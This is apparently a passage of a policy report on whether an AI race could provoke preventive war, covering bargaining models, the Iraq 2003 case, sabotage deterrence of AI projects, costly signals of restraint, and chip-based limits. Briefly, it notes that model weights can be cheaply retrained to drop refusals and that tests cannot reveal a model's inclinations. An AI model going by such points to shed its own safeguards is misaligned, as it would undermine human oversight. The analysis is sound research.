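Fearon expects the weaker state to respond to any threat to its weapons. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. He adds that AI cannot predict a coin toss, so a general who picks a route of attack at random keeps it secret at least until the order goes out. New weapons would also take time, because someone has to build the factories and train the forces after AI has invented them.

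Brundage, in the same volume, is much less reassured because he thinks AI could transform the balance of power within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas, forces and contacts that eventually made their relationship fairly stable. If a government came to believe that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might feel compelled to strike with incomplete information. A state can use Fearon's countermeasures, but it has to put them in place before the threat arrives.

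The two also differ over what AI will be able to do. Fearon sets aside capabilities such as near-universal mind control as fanciful, and admits that he would have no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders. On the evidence they offer, he makes the better case about conquest of a nuclear power, since one surviving submarine might be enough to devastate the attacker's cities. But he accepts that AI could help an attacker seize territory from states without nuclear weapons, or take land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China might, for instance, use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on how far the odds shift in the dispute at hand, so AI could cause a war without giving anyone dominance over the world.

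More recent military analysis also suggests that AI would help both sides. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that American forces use AI to support deception, decentralised command, resistance to cyberattack and large numbers of weapons. Deception is also central to Fearon's argument, because convincing decoys make a disarming strike harder. However, the report gives advice about fighting wars with AI, and it cannot rule out a much more capable system.

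### How likely is a preventive attack?

A state might fear a decisive shift and still not attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

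The two-year example suggests that this difference arises because a state with a monopoly has a good chance of winning as well as a lot to lose. Suppose such a state would win a war today with probability 0.95, but only with probability 0.5 once its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52 and peace at most 1.40, so it attacks. An ordinary state whose chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 if its rival gained a monopoly faces just as large a drop, but fighting now is worth only 0.80 to it and peace could be worth 1.04.

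Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the analysis depends on what kind of shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk of attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

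A little evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what people recommend. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This result fits the model, in which a state that expects a lasting loss of power has less reason to wait. However, participants in an exercise risk nothing by recommending an aggressive response, and such a response need not mean an attack.

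Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who warns governments about powerful AI, since officials who take the warning seriously may become more willing to use force. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor solution, because they could form the same beliefs from rumours and would then be less able to test them.

Mueller points out that China's leaders may see no reason to attack even if they expect the United States to reach AGI first. They might plan to follow closely behind, copy what the Americans had learned and put it to better use, and spying would suit that plan far better than bombing. They might also doubt that the US government could control what an American company had built. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. A slow transition gives rivals time to respond, though Krainin's result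 means that even a slow transition could lead to war if the rivals' decline looked permanent.

Proposals for reducing the danger are meant to change the declining state's choice. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats to attack a rival's AI projects. In its 2026 *AGI Rideout* strategy, RAND recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against whatever military capabilities rivals get from AI. If both worked, an attack on American AI would achieve less and Washington would have less to fear from a Chinese lead, but Beijing would fear an American lead as much as before. Hardening the industry could even increase the pressure to attack for a time, because a rival that can disable American data centres today but expects to be unable to in two years has another reason to act soon.

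## Secret programmes and attacks on mere suspicion

In Powell's model, both states can see a shift in power coming, and the declining state only has to decide whether to fight first. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts happen because a government has chosen to build something, such as a nuclear weapon, and that it may be able to hide this choice. Its rival may then have to decide whether to go to war without knowing whether the weapon exists.

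### Why a state may attack without proof

The model has two states: a deterrer (D), which is stronger today, and a target (T), which may be arming. New weapons take time to build, so for a while D can still fight at the old odds. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two states reason. They dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. D would win a war today with probability 0.9, but only with probability 0.4 once T has its new weapon. They move in this order:

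1. T decides whether to build the weapon, which costs it 5.
2. If T is building, D may find evidence of it. If T isn't, there is nothing to find.
3. D attacks or waits.
4. If D has waited, T reveals the weapon if it has one. D then offers T as much as T could get by fighting, and T accepts.

An attack is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 to D and 9 to T. If D waits and T has no weapon, D offers 9 and keeps 91. If T has the weapon, it could get 0.6 × 90 = 54 by fighting, so D has to offer 54. The table also subtracts T's cost of building the weapon from T's payoff.

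| | D attacks | D waits |
|---|---|---|
| T builds | D gets 81, T gets 4 | D gets 46, T gets 49 |
| T does not build | D gets 81, T gets 9 | D gets 91, T gets 9 |

If D always sees what T is doing, there is no war. D would attack if T were building, because attacking would give it 81 instead of 46, and T would end up with 4 instead of 9. So T doesn't build, and D has no reason to attack. D doesn't have to trust T's promise to stay unarmed, because it can check the promise and punish a breach.

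Now suppose D would detect a secret programme only 60 per cent of the time. If D attacked only on evidence, T would be better off building, since it would get 4 if detected and 49 if not, an average of 22. D knows this, so finding no evidence does little to reassure it. Attacking lowers D's payoff by 10 if T is not building and raises it by 35 if T is. D therefore prefers to attack whenever it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 10 ÷ 45, or about 22 per cent.

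Both states have to be unpredictable. If T never built, D would stop attacking on suspicion and T would be tempted to start building, and if T always built, D would always attack. With these numbers, T builds about 42 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and D attacks about 72 per cent of the time when it has found nothing. Of the attacks D makes without evidence, 78 per cent hit a T that is building nothing. T gains nothing from being able to hide, since it averages 9, just as it would if D could see everything, while D averages 81 instead of 91.

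Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* concludes that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. In the example, making war less destructive has the same effect. If war destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize, D would attack at a suspicion of about 11 per cent, and 89 per cent of its attacks without evidence would be mistaken.

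### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003. The ceasefire after the Gulf War of 1991 had barred Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction, and the American government suspected Saddam Hussein of breaking its terms. American leaders feared a large shift in power, because nuclear weapons would have protected him from any American attempt to remove him. They also expected few losses in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq, because the victory of 1991 had been easy.

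These suspicions were years old by then. Debs and Monteiro attribute the timing of the war to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, the US government lost confidence that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and it worried that Iraq might give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Debs and Monteiro link the decision to the "one percent doctrine" associated with Vice President Dick Cheney, which meant treating an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. In the model, attacking on a 1 per cent suspicion makes sense only if the weapon would harm the attacker at least a hundred times as much as the war would.

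The United States demanded conclusive evidence that Iraq had disarmed. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The political scientist Robert Jervis later judged that nobody could responsibly have concluded from the intelligence then available that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them.

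Even a fully cooperative government would have found it hard to prove beforehand that it had no banned weapons. It can open a suspected factory, but it can't show that there isn't another one elsewhere. Saddam also had reasons to limit what inspectors learned. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to remain unsure what he had. American intelligence had used the inspections of the 1990s to spy on his government, so he could expect new inspectors to help his enemies find him. He also doubted that the United States would go through with a war. He hoped that Russia or France would stop it, or that casualties would turn American opinion against it.

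The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog The Duck of Minerva, accepted much of this but denied that uncertainty caused the war. He wrote that practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, so they acted on a false certainty. By the autumn of 2002 Saddam could see that an invasion was coming and had every incentive to reveal the truth, yet he went on obscuring the facts so that Iran and Iraq's Shia majority would not learn them. Lake also objected that the administration counted only the costs of removing Saddam and ignored those of governing Iraq afterwards. He turned to psychology to explain all of this, because a model of two rational states bargaining with each other does not account for it.

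Debs and Monteiro had already answered part of this, because Lake had made a similar case in an earlier article. They argued that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this can't explain why war came when it did. They also considered his bet on American hesitation risky but not irrational. Lake had asked why bargaining problems that exist everywhere led to war with Iraq and not with North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. They answer that North Korea's conventional forces could do terrible damage to America's allies, which made an attack much more dangerous. A North Korean bomb would also change less, since the United States had few good military options against the country anyway.

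The comparison with North Korea is good evidence for the model. But Lake's point about certainty is serious, because inspectors who find nothing will not persuade a government that has already made up its mind. His point about costs can also be expressed in the model. A government that badly underestimates how destructive a war would be will attack on evidence much too weak. If the war in the example would actually destroy 30 per cent of the prize, not 10, D should attack only when it is at least 86 per cent sure.

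### Secret AI training and the threat of sabotage

In an AI race, the hidden investment might be a very large training run or a project in which AI systems design their own successors. A rival can find the data centre much more easily than it can find out what the chips are working on. It may also be able to attack with smaller losses to itself than an invasion would bring. Suppose D would lose 45 if the system were finished, as before, but only 2 by launching a cyberattack that reliably stopped the project. D would then attack at a suspicion of just over 4 per cent. If the cyberattack had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. Any retaliation D expects adds to its losses from attacking, so the true threshold could be a good deal higher.

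*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this readiness to sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

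This is the peaceful version of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which T holds back because D can see and stop what it does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to sabotage them. Its precedents are the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and more recent cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous programmes, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

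MAIM also works only as long as AI projects remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's proponents therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends nearly the opposite. In the model, a more resilient AI industry discourages mistaken attacks but also makes a real secret programme safer to run.

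### Can a rival see the trigger?

Deterrence of this kind needs a trigger, some activity that rivals can recognise and interrupt in time. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies this as one of the proposal's key assumptions. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest "intelligence recursion", or AI research and development that runs without people, as the trigger.

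Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably observe progress towards superintelligence. Counting chips can miss gains from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Work on superintelligence will also probably be spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can report it. Closer spying is not a simple remedy, because agents who monitor a laboratory can also steal from it, and the other side may see little difference between the two.

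Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. A state that expects its rival to attack on suspicion also has a reason to attack first.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They say this danger exists in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that talks, agreed steps of escalation and inspections would reduce it. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. States have little reason to accept inspections without pressure, which the threat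 of sabotage might provide. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the visibility problem would exist without MAIM, but their comparison with cyberattacks is weaker. If somebody takes down the American power grid, Washington will know that it has happened and the only doubt is how it will respond, whereas with a secret AI project the doubt is whether the rival has done anything at all. If a rival hardens its projects and refuses inspection, Hendrycks and Khoja would also take that as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a state may harden its data centres because it fears a mistaken attack, and Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to do more or less that.

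In 2026 American analysts began to discuss intervention in more practical terms. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which the United States might act to keep China from building AGI, and the means it might use. It also calls for better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Stokes concedes that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, which would leave an intervention without a clear trigger. He also finds that AGI is less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. If so, a suspicious American government would be more likely to attack a project that wasn't a bid for AGI. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wanted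 the government to consider striking Chinese data centres. Stokes also wanted agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That would be sensible, because an agency that sets its standard of proof in advance may find it harder to lower it in a crisis.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a false alarm in the spring of 2026, based on reporting by CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. In the simplified model, D sometimes misses a real programme but never finds evidence of an imaginary one, so the model understates the danger if errors like this are common.

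### Which evidence eases the commitment problem

In this model, better information about a rival can help with a commitment problem, though it usually doesn't. If D can see whether T is building, D can enforce T's promise not to build. T gains 40 by building undetected and loses 5 if D catches it, so even imperfect detection keeps T unarmed if the chance of detection is above 40 ÷ 45, or 89 per cent. If D gave T an extra 5 for staying unarmed, a chance of 78 per cent would be enough.

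How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required such inspections. Daley considers a similar agreement for AI. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance, and each would need assurance that the other had no undeclared runs.

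Evidence about how good a programme is works differently, because an impressive and trustworthy test result could remove a doubt that had been holding a rival back. If D already knows that T is building and learns that the weapon will raise T's chance of winning to 60 per cent, D attacks, and it would have even more reason to at 80 per cent. D would wait only if the expected rise were small enough. At 20 per cent, for example, it would keep 82 by waiting and get 81 by attacking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds that models of preventive war predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift, when states actually have to estimate it from past and present capabilities.

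Evidence that no programme exists helps only if the feared shift depends on a project that a government can decide not to start. If a rival is pulling ahead through ordinary commercial research, evidence that it has no secret training run does little to reassure. The evidence also has to arrive while an attack could still stop the project, and attacking has to leave D better off than accepting the shift. If war would destroy half the prize, D would get 45 by attacking and 70 by waiting, so T could build openly without provoking a war and would have no reason to hold back.

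Inspectors must also be able to recognise the forbidden activity, which is hard when civilian and military AI look alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose that a group of leading states and companies make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by running them on separate hardware.

T also needs to believe that D will leave it alone once T has shown that it is unarmed. If D wants to overthrow T's government anyway, D only learns from proof of disarmament that the attack will be easier. Inspections may also reveal T's other vulnerabilities to an attacker.

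Finally, both sides have to want the warning. Daley thinks they might if each expects AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects a monopoly would have good reason to refuse monitoring. But its rival could not safely treat refusal as proof that it expects one, because states also resist monitoring for other reasons. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept inspectors uncertain about a nuclear programme that he had already dismantled.

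## How a state can signal limited intentions

A government with a lead in AI has good reason to calm rivals who might attack it out of fear. If it does not plan to dominate them, it can say so, but a government that did plan to dominate them would say the same thing. It needs a costly signal, an act that shows its intentions because a government with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

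Patell and Guest examine which signals the United States could use under a strategy they call restraint, in which it would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if powerful AI made this easy. They argue that restraint deserves a place among the options for avoiding a preventive attack, not that it is the best one. They see it as serving American interests rather than as a favour to adversaries, since a war with a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory over the Soviet Union.

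Reassuring a rival tends to be harder than showing resolve. As Yoder points out, growth makes a rising state's threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger. But a rising state that behaves well today may do so only because it is still weak. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro likewise argue that greater power strengthens a state's threats but undermines its assurances, so powerful states have to build a reputation for restraint.

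### Four ways to pay for a signal

Patell and Guest take their list of signals from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

| Signal | What the state pays | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A cost later, but only if it breaks its word | The president publicly promises to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose reputation by breaking the promise |
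| Sunk costs | A cost now, which it cannot recover whatever it does | The government spends a large sum on research into making AI models follow rules |
| Installment costs | A cost later, whatever it does | The government binds itself to fund such research for the next ten years |
| Reducible costs | A cost now, which it can recover by keeping its word | The government places AI chips in a foreign country that can destroy them if the promise fails |

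A single act often combines several of these signals. A state that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally pays a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for upkeep. Altman and Quek (2024) looked for signals that consisted only of sunk costs and found almost no clear cases. They think states prefer to spend the money on something that would also help them win a war or make the war cheaper to fight.

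### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Patell and Guest's model has two states: A, which is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and B, which fears it. With some invented numbers, it runs as follows:

1. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It chooses whether to send a signal.
2. B sees the signal and then attacks or waits. An attack costs each side 10 and stops A from gaining the advantage.
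3. If B has waited, A gains the advantage and either dominates B or leaves the advantage unused. Domination costs B 100. It is worth 60 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get 0.

Suppose A tries to prove its restraint by taking on a sunk cost. A restrained A would spend up to 10, because it would lose 10 in an attack. An aggressive A would spend up to 70, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it gain 60. An aggressive state will therefore match any sum a restrained state would spend, so B learns nothing from the spending. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it dominates B.

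In an ordinary crisis, a sunk cost can show resolve because a state that cares little about the dispute has less to gain by winning it and won't spend as much. The reverse is true when a state signals restraint, because a dishonest state has more to gain from B's trust than an honest one does. B also cannot easily tell how much of the research spending in the table A meant as a signal, because developers and governments want AI models to follow rules anyway.

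Tying hands works differently because A is penalized only if it breaks its promise. To deter an aggressive A, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 60 here. If the penalty is only 50, A still gains 10 by making the promise, waiting for the advantage and then dominating B. With a large enough penalty, both kinds of state will make the promise, because each prefers keeping it to suffering an attack. B can then wait safely because either kind would leave the advantage unused. This solves the commitment problem, although B still doesn't know which kind it faces.

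The promise does reveal A's intentions in one special case. An aggressive A may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, B will build powerful AI of its own and become dangerous. Suppose A expects to lose 15 if this happens, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 75. If A makes the promise, it loses 15 whether or not it keeps its word. If it refuses, B attacks and A loses only 10, so it refuses. A restrained A has no such worry and makes the promise. This difference in behavior requires the penalty to exceed the gain from domination by at least A's loss from an attack. An aggressive A must also expect to lose at least as much from leaving the advantage unused as from an attack. Such a government would be unusual, since it would accept an attack today to avoid living with a lead it could not use. B would learn A's intentions, but there would be a war whenever A was aggressive.

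### Who would impose the penalty?

A state that breaks a public promise usually damages its reputation, but this penalty is probably too small to make the promise credible. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might have little leverage over a state with a decisive advantage.

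The experimental evidence on voters is mixed. Yoder cites studies in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei that found that the prospect of public disapproval could make assurances credible. Allies might also punish a broken promise, but Yoder notes that this matters only if the state values its allies and those allies could manage without its protection.

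The United States could make a broken promise more politically damaging at home by passing a law that gives Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. American governments have argued that legal limits on the president's power to act alone did not apply to air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A 2014 bill, which never became law, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", a term that covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. As Patell and Guest point out, an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner, so a new law would need different wording.

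Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties, because A hands over something valuable in advance and the penalty doesn't depend on anyone being angry later. The deposit must still be at least as large as the gain from domination. Quek found some evidence that people respond to smaller amounts. He told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over territory, and set the cost of its signal at 0, 2 or 10. On a credibility scale from 0 to 6, the threat scored 3.11 when a reducible cost was 0, 4.04 when it was 2 and 4.95 when it was 10. With the other three kinds of signal, raising the cost from 0 to 2 did not make the threat more credible. But these were threats, not promises of restraint, and the participants were members of the public who knew exactly what each signal had cost. A government deciding whether to trust a future superpower would have much more reason to ask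 whether the deposit was large enough.

### When intentions can change

So far A's aims have stayed fixed, which leaves out the type shift problem. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today, but thinks there is a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. Let *c* be the cost to B of attacking and *V* its loss if A dominates it. By waiting, B risks an average loss of *pV*, so it holds back only if

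*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

With *c* = 10 and *V* = 100, B will hold back only if *p* is at most 10 per cent. If A has even a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk passes this limit in the fourth year. If B expected to lose 50 in the fighting instead of 10, it could tolerate more doubt and would hold back until *p* exceeded 50 per cent.

The condition applies only if the penalty would fail to restrain a future government of A. Suppose the penalty is 60 and a new government values domination at 90. That government would gain a net 30 by breaking the promise. A penalty of 100 would restrain the new government too, so B would not need to worry about the change.

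Other measures are meant to reduce *p*. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though B may wonder how they would behave with power nobody has held before. Regular talks would give B new evidence as governments changed. Patell and Guest consider talks useful but weak, because a state gives up nothing by making private assurances.

### Doubt about the advantage itself

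Patell and Guest's formula takes for granted that A will gain the advantage, which a real adversary would probably doubt. To include this doubt in the formula, let *r* be the probability, in B's view, that A gains the advantage at all. If *r* does not depend on A's intentions, B's average loss from waiting is *rpV*, and it holds back only if

*rpV* ≤ *c*

The table keeps *c* at 10 and *V* at 100.

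| Chance that A gains the advantage (*r*) | Highest *p* at which B holds back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

If B thinks the advantage is unlikely, it can tolerate a great deal of doubt about A's intentions. If B puts the chance of the advantage at 10 per cent or less, it would wait even if it were certain that A was aggressive.

Proof of capability can therefore provoke an attack even when intentions stay the same. Suppose B puts *p* at 30 per cent and *r* at 20 per cent. Its average loss from waiting is then 6, so it holds back. If A publishes a trustworthy test result that raises *r* to 50 per cent, the average loss rises to 15 and B prefers to attack. If B also comes to believe that power itself will corrupt A, a smaller increase in *r* would be enough. With *r* at 30 per cent, for example, B would still wait if *p* were 30 per cent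 but would attack if *p* were 40 per cent.

A signal of restraint can have the same side effect. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could loosen the secrecy rules for its most sensitive weapons programmes, so that more members of Congress would learn about any weapon that came out of AI research. They admit that a rival might take the new rules as a hint that such weapons were coming. If the change lowers *p* from 40 to 30 per cent but raises *r* from 20 to 40 per cent, B's average loss from waiting rises from 8 to 12, and an act meant to reassure B has provoked it. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this danger, since a change in the rules is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That seems right for a general rule adopted early, but less so for one announced in a hurry after a breakthrough.

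### Writing restraint into AI models

Some remedies would build restraint into the technology, making it harder for a later government to misuse. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their AI models should behave. A model trained on such a specification would refuse to help its own government dominate another country.

The legal researchers Maas and Olasunkanmi have proposed something similar, which they call treaty-following AI. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), such a system would normally obey its user but refuse any act that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, it would use computing time to work out whether the treaty allowed the act. *Mind The Gap* questions whether an AI system can make such legal judgements.

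A rival would also need to verify that the models behaved this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that existing tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do. It adds that obedience to international agreements may be harder to train than other behaviour because the agreements change. Even a successful test would apply only to the model that inspectors had seen, and the government might have another, undeclared model. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals.

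Refusals would also have to cover much ordinary science, because an AI system that refused to design weapons might still help invent a material or manufacturing method that made new weapons possible. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make every generation pass the limits on to the next, but Patell and Guest warn that this would mean suppressing people's ability to correct an AI system's goals, and much safety work depends on that ability.

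In practice, a clause on sovereignty in the specification would tie a government's hands only modestly. To remove it, the government would have to overrule or replace some of the people responsible for it, who might object in public. Requiring an open process for changing the specification would make removal harder. But the penalty for removal would be tiny compared with the gain from domination, so the clause would restrain only a government that was not very determined.

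### Limits built into chips

Limits in hardware could be harder to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in mechanism that could check how the chips were being used and enforce rules on that use. Such chips could block their own use in large training runs that lacked permission, run only approved models, or stop working unless a trusted body renewed their licence. They could also keep the weights of a powerful model from leaving an approved group of machines.

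An owner could use the chips to bind itself for a fixed period. This suits the problem well, because B may need protection only until it has caught up. A permanent limit would constrain A much more, so A would be less likely to accept it.

However, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a chip can't distinguish a defensive use of AI from an offensive one. A rule against domination would therefore have to restrict something the chip can detect, such as the size of a training run, which would also block a lot of harmless work. A government willing to break the rule openly could move its project to ordinary chips, so the limits would achieve little unless nearly all powerful chips had them. The military might also replace the restricted chips in its weapons with unrestricted ones once a war began.

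It is also unclear who would control the limits. If A could lift them by itself, they would not bind a later government. If B could switch off A's chips, A would have to trust B not to abuse that power. A group of countries could share the authority, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that such schemes are only concepts, with no detailed design. Chips with built-in limits on how many can work together do not exist yet either. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the hardware already in use takes even longer. If an AI race reached its most dangerous point within a few years, these chips would probably arrive too late.

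Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. It would be hard to build a weapon that could tell who had struck first, and each side would try to trick it. A missile that disabled itself on crossing a certain border would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its location. Another idea is a mechanism that would shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar provision, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an automatic penalty is dangerous if a rival can forge the evidence that triggers it.

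### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest find compute the most promising deposit. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States tried to dominate an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

If A deposited money and got it back on a fixed date, an aggressive A could wait and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely, since A loses little by leaving them there. Alternatively, A could get its deposit back some years after its AI had reached an agreed level, which would give B time to catch up or negotiate.

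The hardest question is how large the deposit should be. If an aggressive A gains 60 from domination, losing a deposit of 20 still leaves it 40 ahead. A deposit of that size might still restrain a later government with more modest ambitions, and so lower *p*. But powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would seem trivial by the time it mattered. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or adding things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

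A might also take its chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying them as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so A would have to strike both countries at once. But A has to trust the host as well, because the host could threaten to destroy the chips even if A had not breached the agreement. A deposit large enough to reassure B would give the host a powerful means of blackmail. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they doubt whether it should.

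### Can limited containment reveal intentions?

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, proposes a way to make a rising state's good behaviour believable that does not rely on restraint by the stronger state. Under this proposal, the declining state opposes the rising one to a limited degree, short of war, even while the rising state cooperates. A hostile rising state then has less to gain by pretending to be friendly.

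Suppose, for example, that a hostile rising state can either take something worth 20 now, which reveals its aims, or behave well and gain 60 later. It will behave well, as a benign state would, so its rival cannot tell the two apart. If the rival's containment reduces the later gain to 15, the hostile state will take the 20 now. A benign state wants neither gain and will keep cooperating, so its cooperation now shows that it is benign. In Yoder's model, such signals are informative enough to prevent a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. The disadvantage is that benign states suffer some containment too.

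This is more hopeful than Patell and Guest's result because the two models give the states different choices. In theirs, A has nothing to take before the advantage arrives, and B can only attack or wait. In an AI race, B could use trade restrictions or limited interference to contain A. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, analyse a newer model in which the declining state can choose any response from inaction to full-scale war. They find that the option of a limited response prevents war and lets the rising state show its aims by holding back. But B would have to see how far A had gone, and secret AI projects make that difficult.

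A decisive advantage would also weaken the mechanism. If the later gain were 600, and containment cut it by three quarters as before, a hostile state would still wait for 150 instead of taking 20 now. Limited containment is therefore more useful against a state that hopes for a moderate lead than against one that expects a decisive one. Governments may also fail to learn from the results. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* examines four cases of declining great powers. The cases largely fit his theory, but leaders were mostly unaware that limited opposition could reveal a rival's aims.

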